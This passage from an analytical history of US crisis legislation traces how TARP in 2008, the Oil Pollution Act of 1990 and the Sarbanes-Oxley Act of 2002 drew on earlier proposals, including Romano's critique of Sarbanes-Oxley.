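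On Wednesday night, Treasury and Federal Reserve staff reviewed options for a broad rescue. Swagel says these options were familiar from the spring. Paulson had decided that any large intervention needed explicit approval from Congress. He and Bernanke met congressional leaders on Thursday evening, and the Treasury sent Congress its bill on Saturday.

The Treasury Department's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008) would have let the secretary buy mortgage-related assets from any financial institution headquartered in the United States, on whatever terms the secretary chose. The limit was $700 billion "outstanding at any one time", so the Treasury could have sold some assets and bought more. The power would have lasted two years. The secretary would have reported to Congress after three months and then twice a year. Section 8 barred any court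 or agency from reviewing the secretary's decisions.

*Bailout tab*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported the next day that such sweeping powers had virtually no precedent in American history. Swagel says the Treasury meant the text as a starting point, but admits that sending something so sparse was a mistake. The text was so short that Congress had to write almost all the safeguards itself, during a panic and six weeks before a presidential election.

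Congress kept the $700 billion but released it in instalments. The Treasury could use $250 billion at first and another $100 billion without going back to Congress, but Congress could block the remaining $350 billion. The law also replaced section 8's immunity from review with oversight by a special inspector general, a Congressional Oversight Panel and the government's auditors.

Firms that took part had to accept what Swagel considers fairly modest limits on executive pay. They also had to give the government warrants, which are rights to buy their shares later at a fixed price, so that taxpayers would gain if the firms recovered. A ban on "unjust enrichment" stopped the Treasury from paying more for a security than its seller had paid.

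Two other additions restored parts of the April memo that the three-page bill had left out. If the Treasury started buying assets, it had to set up a programme to insure them, funded by premiums from the banks. It also had to encourage refinancing through an existing scheme for struggling homeowners. Both ideas were being discussed in 2008, so members of Congress may not have taken them from the memo.

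Negotiators reached agreement late on Saturday 27 September, but on Monday the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. Many House Republicans disliked the plan on principle, but Paul Ryan, a future Speaker, supported it. According to the Miller Center interview, Ryan told colleagues that if they prevented a crisis, nobody would know and they would get no credit.

The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 per cent that day, its largest one-day fall since October 1987, and more than $1 trillion of market value disappeared. The Senate then passed an amended version. The House followed on Friday 3 October by 263 votes to 171, and Bush signed it as the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act. Votes changed partly out of fear and partly because the second bill contained unrelated spending, which Gordon and Muller (2010), in *Avoiding Eight-Alarm Fires in the Political Economy of Systemic Risk Management*,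 point out might cost more than TARP.

### Did asking for the money make the crisis worse?

Gordon and Muller, two lawyers, argue that it did. To get the money, the president, Paulson and Bernanke had to describe the coming disaster in public, and consumers and businesses all cut back at once. An index of expected share price swings was about 31 on the day Lehman went bankrupt. It rose to 36 as officials made their case to Congress and to 48 on the day the House rejected the bill.

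Swagel agrees that the way the Treasury proposed TARP must have contributed to the fall in spending, but thinks spending would probably have fallen anyway. The effect of the politics is hard to isolate. The index peaked at 80 on 20 November, seven weeks after the Act passed, when Citigroup was in danger, and two of the largest bank failures in American history happened around the time of the first vote.

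The lawyers proposed a standing $1 trillion emergency fund, paid for by fees on large financial firms. The Treasury could use it if the Federal Reserve and the agency that insures bank deposits agreed. Congress could write the rules in calmer conditions, and officials would not have to frighten the country to get the money. Congress might have refused in 2008, and might refuse next time, so the lawyers' argument does not depend on blaming the debate for the recession.

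Swagel's account of the spring suggests that this would be hard to enact. Members who would not vote for $500 billion in a fairly calm April would be very unlikely to vote for twice as much in a calmer year. The best chance was probably soon after the crisis, when Gordon and Muller were writing.

### From assets to bank shares

Paulson had preferred asset purchases since the spring, partly because he disliked government ownership of banks. He also worried that talk of it would scare investors, since the government had just taken stakes of about 80 per cent in AIG and the two mortgage companies. But between the two House votes, as more banks failed, Bernanke and several aides told Paulson that buying assets would probably not be enough. Paulson agreed, according to Jester and colleagues, and told Bush that the government would probably need to put capital into banks.

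Swagel insists that TARP was not a "bait-and-switch" and that Paulson meant to buy assets. His account is convincing for 20 September but less so for 3 October, when Paulson already expected to spend some of the money on bank shares.

The Act allowed this because it defined "troubled assets" in two ways. The first covered mortgages and anything based on or related to them. The second covered "any other financial instrument" whose purchase the secretary judged necessary for financial stability, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve. A bank's shares are financial instruments, whether or not the bank is in trouble. The Treasury later relied on the second definition to rescue carmakers.

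Swagel argues that even the three-page bill would have allowed share purchases, because shares in a company that makes mortgages are securities "related to" mortgages. That reading is strained, although under section 8 no court could have overruled it. The Act's second definition made such a reading unnecessary.

Gordon and Muller call the wider authority a "fortuitous accident" of the legislative process, but Jester and colleagues recall that they had doubts about relying on asset purchases alone and thought it important that any law give the Treasury broad powers. They were writing ten years later, when the broad wording had proved useful, but their account is plausible because officials had listed share purchases as an option in April 2008.

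The Treasury designed its Capital Purchase Program in days. On 13 October Paulson called the heads of the nine largest banks to the Treasury and asked them to accept government money, and the department announced the programme the next day. A bank could sell the Treasury preferred stock worth 1 to 3 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. The government had also bought preferred stock from banks after the 1933 crisis. Such stock pays a fixed dividend and usually carries no vote. The dividend was 5 per cent for five years, then rose to 9 per cent to encourage banks to repay.

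The terms were generous because the Treasury had no legal power to make a bank take part. It also wanted healthy banks to join, so that accepting the money would not mark a bank as weak.

Buying shares in banks had practical advantages over buying their bad assets. Banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, each with its own pool of loans, and advisers told the Treasury that even small test auctions would probably have to wait until December. A dollar of new capital could also support $8 to $12 of lending, whereas spending it on bad assets would remove only a dollar of them.

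Staff kept developing the auctions and by 26 October thought they could make them work. Paulson cancelled them that day and announced the decision on 12 November. Staff expected to spend $5 billion to $10 billion a month, so spending the money could have taken two years or more, and the Treasury wanted to keep what remained for further rescues. Congress's safeguards had also made the auctions harder to run. Each bid had to combine the price of a security with the value of warrants in the bank selling it, so bids from different banks were difficult to compare.

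### How much the memo had prepared

The memo named the option the Treasury eventually used but did not specify its terms. Staff later did some work on capital programmes in which the government would match private investment. By October almost no private investors were willing to put money into banks, so this design was useless. Swagel writes that its replacement went from "not far past the starting line" to completion in four days.

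Without the memo, the Treasury would probably have considered the same options. Swagel traces the idea of buying toxic assets to people in the financial markets who kept suggesting it. Academic economists were publicly calling for capital injections by late September, and several European governments were taking over failing banks in early October. Drafting the memo still let officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve argue about the options beforehand. This may have saved them some time on the night of 17 September, but most of the delay after that was in Congress.

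People still disagree about whether asset purchases were the wrong plan to have ready. Many economists said at the time that they were. They argued that paying the market price for a bad asset would give a bank more cash but no more capital, so the plan could work only if the government overpaid. Swagel replied that announcing the plan would raise prices by bringing a large buyer into the market, so the government could pay the new price and still leave banks better off than before. His argument is sound in principle, but share prices kept falling after Congress passed the Act, and the Treasury came to doubt that it could buy enough assets to matter.

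Swagel's better defence is that Congress would not have passed a request to buy stakes in banks. He believes it would have won no Republican votes in the House, and that Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill alone. If so, asset purchase was useful mainly as a proposal that Congress could accept. Nobody can test this, and the House at first rejected the asset plan too. This defence also does not excuse the lack of preparation, because the Treasury could have asked for broad powers while privately working out how to buy shares. Brookings' *Making the Rescue Package Work*, written just after the Act passed, argued for using the Act to buy both assets and shares.

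### What happened to the money

The government announced the first capital injections together with a guarantee of new bank debt. The two calmed the markets somewhat, though their effects cannot be separated. The extra interest banks charged each other for a one-month loan, a measure of their distrust, had risen to nearly 3.5 percentage points. It fell to about one point, still twice its level before Lehman failed. Citigroup and Bank of America needed more help within months.

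By 27 January 2009 the Treasury had put $194.2 billion into 317 institutions. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *Assessing Treasury's Strategy* (2009) found in April that the government had spent or committed $590.4 billion of the $700 billion. McCormick puts the eventual investment in the banking system at about $245 billion across more than 700 institutions.

Jester and colleagues report few losses on the bank investments and an overall profit for taxpayers. TARP as a whole, which also paid for carmakers, AIG and help for homeowners, ended up costing about $31 billion. A profit on the bank shares does not mean the government charged a fair price for the risk. Warren Buffett got better terms when he invested in Goldman Sachs that September than the Treasury did a few weeks later.

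Banks kept most of their toxic assets. In August 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) reported that banks still held billions of dollars' worth and that these remained very difficult to sell.

Homeowners waited longer for help than the banks, as the memo had warned. By November 2008 Treasury officials had concluded that Congress would not release the second half of the money unless about $50 billion of it went to preventing foreclosures. In March 2009 the Obama administration introduced a programme that subsidised lower interest rates for people struggling to pay their mortgages. Swagel describes it as a refinement of a proposal that Treasury staff had developed in October 2007, when Congress was reluctant to spend public money on borrowers it considered irresponsible.

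## The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989. Unlike the Treasury's confidential ten-page memo of 2008, the oil spill bill then before Congress had been public for almost fourteen years. The House had passed versions of it in five Congresses, and Walter Jones, a Democrat from North Carolina, had introduced the latest, H.R. 1465, eight days before the accident.

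Congress still took almost seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill to enact a law, longer than it later took to create the Department of Homeland Security after the September 11 attacks. The Oil Pollution Act kept the old House bill's framework of a liability rule and a compensation fund. The House bill would also have displaced state spill laws, and disagreement over that issue had blocked it since the 1970s. The Act instead left state laws in place.

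### Fourteen years of bills

After several large spills in the late 1960s, Congress made shipowners pay to clean up spilled oil, up to a limit. It then passed separate rules for oil from the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and for deepwater ports, and asked the attorney general to recommend a single system. In July 1975, President Gerald Ford's administration responded with a finished draft, the *Comprehensive Oil Pollution Liability and Compensation Act of 1975* (White House, 1975). It would have made a ship's owner strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, for up to $20 million. A fee of up to three cents a barrel would have paid for a $200 million fund to compensate people for damage above that limit.

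*Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) describes what happened to the proposal over the next fourteen years. Jones was one of the bill's original sponsors and had chaired the House Merchant Marine and Fisheries Committee since 1981, so he takes the House's side, but he is frank about how often the bill failed.

The committee approved the first version in August 1976, but Congress adjourned that October without enacting it. Two months later the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground near Nantucket Island and leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons of oil. The House passed a new bill in September 1977 by 322 votes to 59. In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz spilled 68 million gallons off the coast of France. The Senate passed its own version that October, but only ten days remained in the session, too few to reconcile two very different bills.

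In June 1979 the Ixtoc I well blew out in Mexican waters and leaked at least 125 million gallons of oil over nine months, more than any earlier spill. The House passed its next oil spill bill in September 1980 by 288 votes to 11. By then Congress was more worried about toxic waste dumps, so the sponsors attached their bill to a waste cleanup bill. Negotiators dropped the oil provisions at the end, and the oil fund's nickname, "Superfund", came to refer to the waste law.

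Two of these spills were several times larger than the 11 million gallons from the Exxon Valdez, which was only 35th on a list of the world's tanker spills since 1967 (Ramseur, 2010, *Oil Spills in U.S. Coastal Waters*). But the Amoco Cadiz and Ixtoc I spills happened in other countries' waters, and the Argo Merchant grounded in international waters, which probably made it easier for Congress to do nothing.

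The Reagan administration opposed the bill from 1981 until May 1984. The House kept attaching it to other legislation, including two more Superfund bills and two budget bills, and each time the Senate removed it or took no action. In September 1986 the Senate passed a bill by George Mitchell of Maine, only the second such bill it had passed in eleven years. Negotiators worked until the last minutes of the session but did not reach agreement.

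### Whose law would apply

The main obstacle was preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Ramseur reports that 28 states had oil spill liability laws by 1989, and 19 of them did not limit what a spiller might owe. Jones's committee wanted one national limit so that shipowners, insurers and victims would all deal with the same rules. In 1976 it had considered unlimited liability for cleanup costs and decided that nobody could insure against it.

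Under the House bill, the oil industry would in effect pay for the fund and accept strict liability in exchange for the states losing the power to demand more. Oil and tanker companies supported this preemption of state law. Environmental groups and many coastal states thought it was too much to give up, and the Senate generally sided with them.

International agreements made a compromise harder to reach. Two conventions limited a tanker owner's liability and provided further compensation from a fund financed by companies that received oil. Protocols agreed in 1984 would eventually have raised the total available for a spill to $260 million. GAO, Congress's audit office, had pointed out in 1983 that the conventions would override state liability limits for seagoing tankers. Joining them would therefore have required preempting some state law, even if Congress otherwise wanted to leave it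 alone.

The House made a partial concession by letting states keep their own compensation funds in its 1986 and 1987 versions, though the 1987 version still displaced state liability laws. Mitchell's bill left all state law in place and put no federal limit on a shipowner's liability.

### A tax with no law to pay for

One part of the proposal became law before the Exxon Valdez accident. In 1986 budget negotiators removed the House's oil spill provisions from a larger bill but kept the tax that was meant to finance them. The tax was 1.3 cents a barrel, the rate the House's tax committee had proposed in 1980. Collection would begin only if Congress passed a spill law by 1 September 1987. Congress missed that deadline and later extended it to the end of 1990.

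Congress had also created the fund that the tax would fill, but nobody could spend from it. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *THE OIL SPILL LIABILITY TRUST FUND (OSLTF)*, the fund was already four years old when the Oil Pollution Act authorised its use. Unlike the standing powers that Roosevelt used to close the banks, these clauses gave officials nothing they could use in an emergency. But by passing them, Congress had already accepted the principle of taxing oil to pay for spills.

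Congress let the tax take effect before it passed the spill law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the tax first took effect on 1 January 1990, at 5 cents a barrel. The House and Senate agreed on the Act more than six months later.

### From the committee to the floor

Mitchell, who had become Senate majority leader in January 1989, introduced a new bill eleven days after the Exxon Valdez spill. George H. W. Bush's administration sent Congress its own proposal in May. On 21 June Jones's committee approved H.R. 1465, after voting 26 to 16 for his amendment, which preempted state liability laws and barred states from taxing oil to pay for damage that the federal fund would cover.

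Almost three months after the country's worst tanker spill, the committee still held its old position. Within three days of the vote, ships spilled oil off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and near Houston, according to *30 Years Ago*, a timeline by NOAA, the federal ocean agency.

The Senate passed its bill in August. Commenting on a related House bill in *Statement of Administration Policy*, Bush (1989) opposed any amendment that would remove the preemption needed to join the conventions. The administration also opposed lifting the liability limits for ordinary, rather than gross, negligence because it feared that shipowners would respond by setting up shell companies with few assets.

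The House took up preemption on 8 November. Billy Tauzin, a Louisiana Democrat, tried to protect the committee's position and lost 151 to 270, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Oil Spill Liability / State Pre-Emption*. The House then voted 279 to 143 to preserve state laws. The winning amendments came from George Miller of California and Gerry Studds of Massachusetts, who had originally sponsored the bill with Jones. The Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* reports that Miller called the vote a response to constituents' outrage over the Exxon Valdez.

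The House also narrowly voted to remove the liability limits in cases of ordinary negligence. The next day it reversed that decision by 197 votes to 185 (Voteview, *101st Congress > House > Vote 334*) and then passed the bill by 375 to 5.

Grumbles and Manley (1995), in *The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, write that after the Exxon Valdez spill the old stalemate "seemed to disappear overnight". That may describe the mood in Congress, but the House took longer to change its position on state law, as the committee vote in June shows. The full House responded more to public anger than did the committee that had spent fourteen years on the bill.

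### The stalled conference

The two chambers' negotiators did not meet until 25 April 1990. Oil lobbyists had welcomed the delay because it gave them more time to win changes. But more tanker accidents happened in the meantime, as Crow (1990) observed that June in *WATCHING WASHINGTON FRESH SPILLS MAY PROD LAWMAKERS*. In February the American Trader punctured its hull on its own anchor off Huntington Beach, California. In March a barge exploded near New York, and in June the Mega Borg burned off the Texas coast and released 5.1 million gallons of oil.

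The negotiators were divided over state law and the conventions, but double hulls attracted the most attention. A double-hulled tanker has a second layer of steel between its cargo and the sea. The Senate's bill did not require double hulls, but senators proposed the requirement during the conference, with the administration's support. The industry asked Congress to wait for a scientific study due that autumn. A manager at BP's shipping company argued that the aviation industry concentrates on avoiding crashes rather than designing planes to survive hitting mountains.

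Conferees reached agreement on 26 July. At the last meeting Jones added a temporary ban on oil drilling off North Carolina, which neither chamber had passed. Some House members objected to how he added it but were determined to finish the bill, according to EPA's *Oil Spill Bill* (1990), a memo with a summary of the agreement. The Senate approved the Act by 99 votes to 0 on 2 August, and the House by 360 to 0 the next day. Bush (1990) called the drilling ban "highly objectionable" but signed the Act on 18 August.

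Although the bill was already public and most members had voted for it before, it did not pass quickly because they had never agreed on its most important clause. Committees amended the bill, the House debated and changed it on the floor, and negotiators spent months on the details.

### What survived from the earlier bills

The Act's text contains direct evidence that Congress reused old material. The 1975 draft tied interest on late payments to published rates on "commercial and finance company paper of maturities of 180 days or less", a form of short-term company debt. The *Oil Pollution Act of 1990* (U.S. Congress, 1990) repeats this formula almost word for word. Both texts also let the government set lower liability limits for some types of onshore facility and require reports on whether to change the limits.

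The table compares the Act with the main House and Senate proposals.

| | House committee bills | Senate bill of 1986 | Act of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker owner's liability limit | $60 million (1987) | None | $1,200 per gross ton, with a minimum of $10 million for larger tankers |
| Offshore facility's liability limit | $75 million (1987) | None | $75 million plus all cleanup costs |
| Maximum from the fund per spill | $1 billion (June 1989) | $500 million | $1 billion |
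| Immediate cleanup money for a state | $100,000 (1987) | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| State liability laws | Displaced | Kept | Kept |

The Act set liability limits far above those in existing law, but closer to those in the House's later bills. Under the old rate of $150 a ton, the owner of a 50,000-ton tanker owed at most $7.5 million. Under the Act, the same owner could owe $60 million, the same figure as in the 1987 House bill, and the owner of a tanker twice that size could owe $120 million.

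Shipowners could also lose the new limits more easily. The 1975 draft and the first House bill would have lifted the limits only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, while the Act also lifts them when a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule causes the spill. But the negotiators decided not to make the oil's owners share the shipowner's liability, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CONFEREES AGREE ON OIL SPILL LIABILITY MEASURE FOR U.S* (1990).

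H.R. 1465 would have put the 1984 protocols into effect once the Senate ratified them. The conferees decided against joining because the protocols would have overridden stricter federal and state laws. The double-hull requirement was the largest addition. People had proposed double bottoms for tankers since at least 1976, but Jones's history of the liability bills does not mention them.

The final act's approach to state law predated the Exxon Valdez spill. Mitchell's 1986 bill had already left state laws alone and offered states the same $250,000 for immediate cleanup. The spill helped the Senate's old proposal defeat the House's. The environmentalist Clifton Curtis credited the spill with making the final bill so strong.

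Even without these bills, Congress would almost certainly have passed a spill law after the accident. That law would probably have combined strict liability with an industry-financed fund, since the Trans-Alaska Pipeline law already did. The old drafts saved work on the details, but the years of argument had also fixed the two sides in their positions. Without the accident, the House would probably have kept insisting on preemption, and Congress might not have passed a law before the tax deadline at the end of 1990.

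### Fewer spills, for several reasons

Tankers and barges spilled far less oil in American waters in the 1990s than in the 1980s. Ramseur thinks the main causes were the Act's threat of heavy liability and the example of the Exxon Valdez spill, which cost about $2 billion to clean up and did another $1 billion in damage to natural resources, not counting private claims. Tougher state laws may also have helped. International pollution standards that took effect in 1983 probably explain part of the longer-term decline in the number of spills.

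Double hulls cannot explain much of the early improvement, because the Act did not require the first single-hull tankers to retire until 1995. Congress had ordered a review of the double-hull requirement, and the first report from that review, published by National Academies Press, found it hard to separate the requirement's effects and costs from those of higher liability and stricter inspections. According to the report, tanker companies would bear the costs and perhaps pass them on in oil prices. The United States persuaded the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, to adopt a similar rule in 1992. After that, most new tankers would have needed double hulls or an equivalent design even without the American law.

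Bush had feared that large shippers would avoid American ports and leave the trade to small companies that could not pay for a spill. Tanker owners were still weighing that risk a year later, according to *U.S. OIL SPILL LAW TO CAUSE GROWING TANKER PROBLEM* (Price, 1991). The fall in spill volumes suggests that any shippers that left were not replaced by companies that spilled more.

### The cap after Deepwater Horizon

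On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven people. The well released about 206 million gallons of oil before crews contained it in July. The Act made the responsible companies pay all the cleanup costs, but capped their liability for other damage at $75 million. The House committee had used the same figure for offshore facilities in 1981 and again in 1987. The Act told the president to adjust the limits for inflation at least every three years, but the $75 million cap had not changed since 1990.

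BP and the other companies paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars. That figure includes cleanup, which the cap did not cover, but it still shows how little the cap would have protected victims if the companies had been able to rely on it. They might not have been able to, because the Act removes the cap for gross negligence or a breach of safety rules. But victims would have had to prove either one in court, and a smaller company might have run out of money first. The fund could not have covered the shortfall, since it could pay no more than $1 billion per spill, a limit Congress has since raised to $1.5 billion.

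The tax that finances the fund has been less durable than the rest of the Act. It lapsed at the end of 1994, and the fund's balance had fallen to $485 million by the time Congress revived the tax in 2006. The balance had recovered to $9.6 billion by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The IRS confirmed that the tax expired again on 31 December 2025, and The Tax Adviser reported in June 2026 that Congress had not renewed it.

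## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules for American companies that sell shares to the public and for the accountants who audit them. President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. As with the Oil Pollution Act, the House and Senate had competing bills, and a disaster helped the Senate's stricter version win.

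Proposals that are ready when a crisis comes may not be good ones. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argued that in passing the Act, Congress enacted old ideas that the available research did not support.

### Auditors with something else to sell

Federal law requires a public company to hire an independent accounting firm to audit its accounts. Investors depend on the audit because they cannot inspect the books themselves, but the company pays for it. This conflict of interest grew as accounting firms sold more consulting to the companies they audited. An auditor who challenged a client's reported profits could lose a consulting contract worth more than the audit.

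In 1988 the five largest accounting firms earned 55 per cent of their revenue from accounting and auditing and 22 per cent from management consulting. By 1999 they earned 31 per cent from accounting and auditing and 50 per cent from consulting. Senator Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, cited these figures in the Congressional Record's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002). They came from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets.

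Companies also corrected their published accounts 464 times between 1998 and 2000, more than in the previous ten years combined. Consulting was one possible cause. Another was executive pay tied to the share price, which gave executives a reason to exaggerate profits.

### The weakened rule of 2000

In 1977 a Senate subcommittee considered separating auditing from consulting, but the next year a commission set up by the accountants' professional body found no evidence that consulting harmed audits. After a bribery scandal, Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which required companies to have internal controls, the procedures that keep their records accurate. Stock exchanges also began requiring audit committees, groups of directors who deal with the auditor. By 1999 the exchanges required every committee member to be independent of management, with some exceptions.

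Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC under President Bill Clinton, wanted to stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audited. At his request, the profession's own oversight body set up a Panel on Audit Effectiveness. The panel reviewed 126 audits, including 37 in which the auditor had also sold the client services other than tax work. It found no case where these services had harmed the audit, and thought they had improved it in about a quarter of the 37. The SEC replied that "[s]tudies cannot always confirm what common sense makes clear."

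Romano treats that reply as a sign that Levitt's SEC cared little about evidence. But the panel's sample was too small to reliably detect a rare problem. If consulting had compromised one audit in a hundred, a review of 37 audits would still have had about a 69 per cent chance of finding nothing.

The accountants fought the proposal with support from both parties in Congress. Levitt's term was about to end with Clinton's, so he settled for a weaker rule in November 2000. The rule required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other work. It also restricted nine services, but existing guidelines already covered seven. The SEC had to drop its proposed bans on designing a client's financial computer systems and on running its internal audits.

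Companies began publishing the fees they paid their auditors in 2001, the year Enron collapsed. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Race to Restore Confidence*, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for other work than for the audit.

### Two bills before WorldCom

Enron disclosed accounting problems of about $1 billion in the autumn of 2001 and filed for bankruptcy that December. The following March, prosecutors charged Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, with obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, and the firm collapsed within months. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

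By then Harvey Pitt, a lawyer who had represented the accountants against Levitt, chaired the SEC. In January 2002 Pitt proposed a new private body to oversee auditors' ethics and competence, but the SEC would keep most of the authority. Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, introduced a House bill that left the SEC to design the new regulator. The bill also wrote the existing consulting rule into law and added the two services Levitt had been forced to drop from it, which the accountants no longer defended. The House passed the bill on 24 April by 334 to 90.

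Democrats controlled the Senate by one vote because Jim Jeffords of Vermont had left the Republican Party in 2001. His departure made Sarbanes chairman of the Senate Banking Committee in place of Phil Gramm of Texas, who favoured deregulation and whose wife was an Enron director. Sarbanes held ten hearings, and his staff took advice from Levitt and Lynn Turner, Levitt's former chief accountant at the SEC.

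The committee was to vote on the resulting bill on 21 May, but Sarbanes lacked the votes and cancelled the meeting. He then negotiated with Mike Enzi of Wyoming, a Republican and the only accountant in the Senate. They and their staffs settled the last details on the night of 17 June. Enzi won seats for accountants on the new oversight board. He also won agreement that the board would keep its inspection reports partly confidential and its disciplinary cases secret until all appeals to the SEC were over. The committee approved the bill the next day by 17 votes to 4.

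Even then, Senate leaders could not find time for a debate before September. The bill's supporters feared that by then share prices might recover and the public would lose interest.

On 25 June WorldCom announced that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. It had recorded everyday costs as long-term investments, a much simpler fraud than Enron's. The Senate took up the bill on 8 July and passed it on 15 July by 97 votes to 0. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy the following weekend, and share prices reached their lowest point of the month on 23 July.

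House and Senate negotiators agreed on a text the next day. Sarbanes said in the Congressional Record's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) that the final text closely tracked the Senate bill in every central provision. Both chambers took it up on 25 July. The House approved it by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, according to the SEC Historical Society's *WorldCom and the Rush to Legislate*.

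### What WorldCom changed

The committee had approved its text a week before WorldCom's announcement, so the scandal cannot explain most of what the Act contains. The scandal led the Senate to vote in July instead of September at the earliest, and it defeated the Republicans' plan to weaken the bill later. Gramm had urged Republicans to vote for the Senate bill so that negotiators could move it closer to the House version, but by late July few of them wanted to be seen holding up a law against corporate fraud. Business groups were also divided. The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, supported the Senate bill, and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

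The SEC Historical Society thinks Oxley's bill would probably have been the basis for reform if the scandals had ended with Enron. That may be a slight overstatement, since Sarbanes's bill had passed committee 17–4 and would have had some influence on any compromise. But the final law would almost certainly have been milder.

Oxley's bill was also ready, so Congress could have passed some kind of law that summer without Sarbanes's text. Having Sarbanes's bill ready mainly affected what the law contained. Once opinion shifted, the Senate could pass a stricter law within three weeks because it was already written.

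Senators offered 122 amendments and adopted 13. During the debate, they added longer prison terms for fraud, the ban on loans to executives, and more time for investors to sue, an extension that the SEC and plaintiffs' lawyers had sought without success in 1995.

### The provisions and their sources

The table shows where the main provisions came from.

| Provision of the Act | Source before Enron's collapse | Source between Enron and the Act |
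|---|---|---|
| Oversight board for auditors | Congressional investigations of the profession from 1976 onward | Pitt's plan; a bill by Senators Christopher Dodd and Jon Corzine |
| Ban on selling consulting to audit clients | Levitt's proposed rule of 2000 | Oxley's bill, in a milder form |
| Independent audit committees | Stock exchange rules of 1999 | Turner's proposal to end the exceptions |
| Certification of accounts by executives | Duty to sign the annual report | Turner's testimony; Bush's plan of March 2002 |
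| Reports on internal controls | Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 | Testimony by Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit office |
| Ban on loans to executives | None | A proposal to disclose loans |

The ban on consulting is the provision most easily traced to earlier proposals. The Senate bill banned the services listed in the 2000 rule and added the two that Levitt had failed to get banned. Auditors could still sell other services, such as tax work, if the client's audit committee approved. Congress therefore went further than the SEC had been able to, but it did not enact Levitt's total ban.

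The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board replaced a system in which the profession largely paid for its own supervision and accounting firms reviewed each other's work. The board has five full-time members, sets standards for audits and can punish firms. Every year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms every three years. Sarbanes credited Dodd and Corzine's bill as the basis for much of the Act's first two titles, which cover the board and auditors' independence. That bill was a response to Enron, but complaints about the profession's self-regulation were much older.

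Certification requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to vouch personally for its financial reports. Turner suggested it to the Senate committee after seeing it used abroad, and Bush included a version in a ten-point plan on 7 March. The House committee rejected it by one vote. Sarbanes showed little interest in it, so Bush's support probably did more than Turner's testimony to get it into the bill.

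Section 404 of the Act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year and the auditor to report on that assessment. The 1977 law had required companies to have the controls but not to report on them. At the Senate hearings, Bowsher recommended a similar report, to be reviewed by the auditor. A 1991 banking law had already imposed much the same duty on large banks.

Only the ban on loans to executives had no earlier source. State law had allowed such loans for decades without much dispute. Executives at Enron, WorldCom and other troubled companies had borrowed large sums, sometimes hundreds of millions of dollars. Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, suggested that companies disclose loans and let shareholders vote on large ones. Sarbanes asked six other witnesses about this, and only one wanted a ban, so his bill required only disclosure.

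On 9 July Bush called on company boards to stop lending to their executives, apparently as a voluntary step. Three days later Senator Charles Schumer of New York proposed a legal ban, which the Senate accepted at once, without debate or a recorded vote. Lawyers soon worried that its wording also covered ordinary benefits, including a common type of life insurance and arrangements for employees to buy shares with stock options. The ban was the least prepared provision in the act and one of the worst drafted, though a day's debate might have improved it as much as years of preparation.

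### Romano's argument

Romano examined four provisions: independent audit committees, the consulting ban, the loan ban and certification. All four regulated corporate governance, which federal law had mostly left to the states. Romano did not assess the oversight board, so the article's conclusions, even if right, do not apply to much of the Act.

Romano calls many of the Act's provisions "recycled ideas" that policy entrepreneurs, mostly former SEC officials, presented as responses to Enron's collapse. Levitt is the clearest example of such an entrepreneur, and Romano calls him a textbook case of Kingdon's theory. Romano's account of the provisions fits the consulting ban and the audit committee rule well, and certification less well. Romano accepts that it does not fit the loan ban.

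Romano also argues that research did not support the provisions. Sixteen studies had tested whether fully independent audit committees improved a company's performance or reduced false accounting. Ten found no benefit and one had mixed results. Five found a benefit, but Romano considers three of those unreliable. A few studies found that a director with financial expertise helped more than complete independence did, yet the Act required companies only to disclose whether their committee had such an expert.

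Romano counts 25 studies of whether auditors' consulting work affects the quality of their audits. Fifteen found no connection, and one found none among the five largest firms. Three found that consulting improved audits. Five found that it harmed them, and one found harm in only one version of its analysis. The best-known study to find harm, by Richard Frankel and colleagues, reported a result that did not hold up when other researchers refined its methods.

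The evidence on the other two provisions was thin. One study of executive loans, published after the Act, found that a loan to buy 100 shares raised an executive's holding by only eight shares on average. Romano still concludes that a complete ban was an obvious mistake, because loans could give executives a stake in the company's success. The two studies of certification disagreed, and Romano says more research was needed.

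Romano says Congress ignored the research that existed. The two committees heard 63 witnesses. Only five mentioned any data on whether consulting harmed audits, and members of Congress did not follow up when three of those witnesses cited evidence against a ban. The only study any member mentioned was the one by Frankel and colleagues. On the floor, members said almost nothing about the three provisions other than the consulting ban.

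Romano blames the crisis for this neglect. The main television networks' evening news carried 471 stories about corporate scandals between January and July 2002, up from 52 in the same months of 2001. Accountants and business groups, whose position best matched the research, had lost their political influence. Romano concludes that Congress should make the four provisions optional and routinely review laws passed in emergencies.

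### How much the studies show

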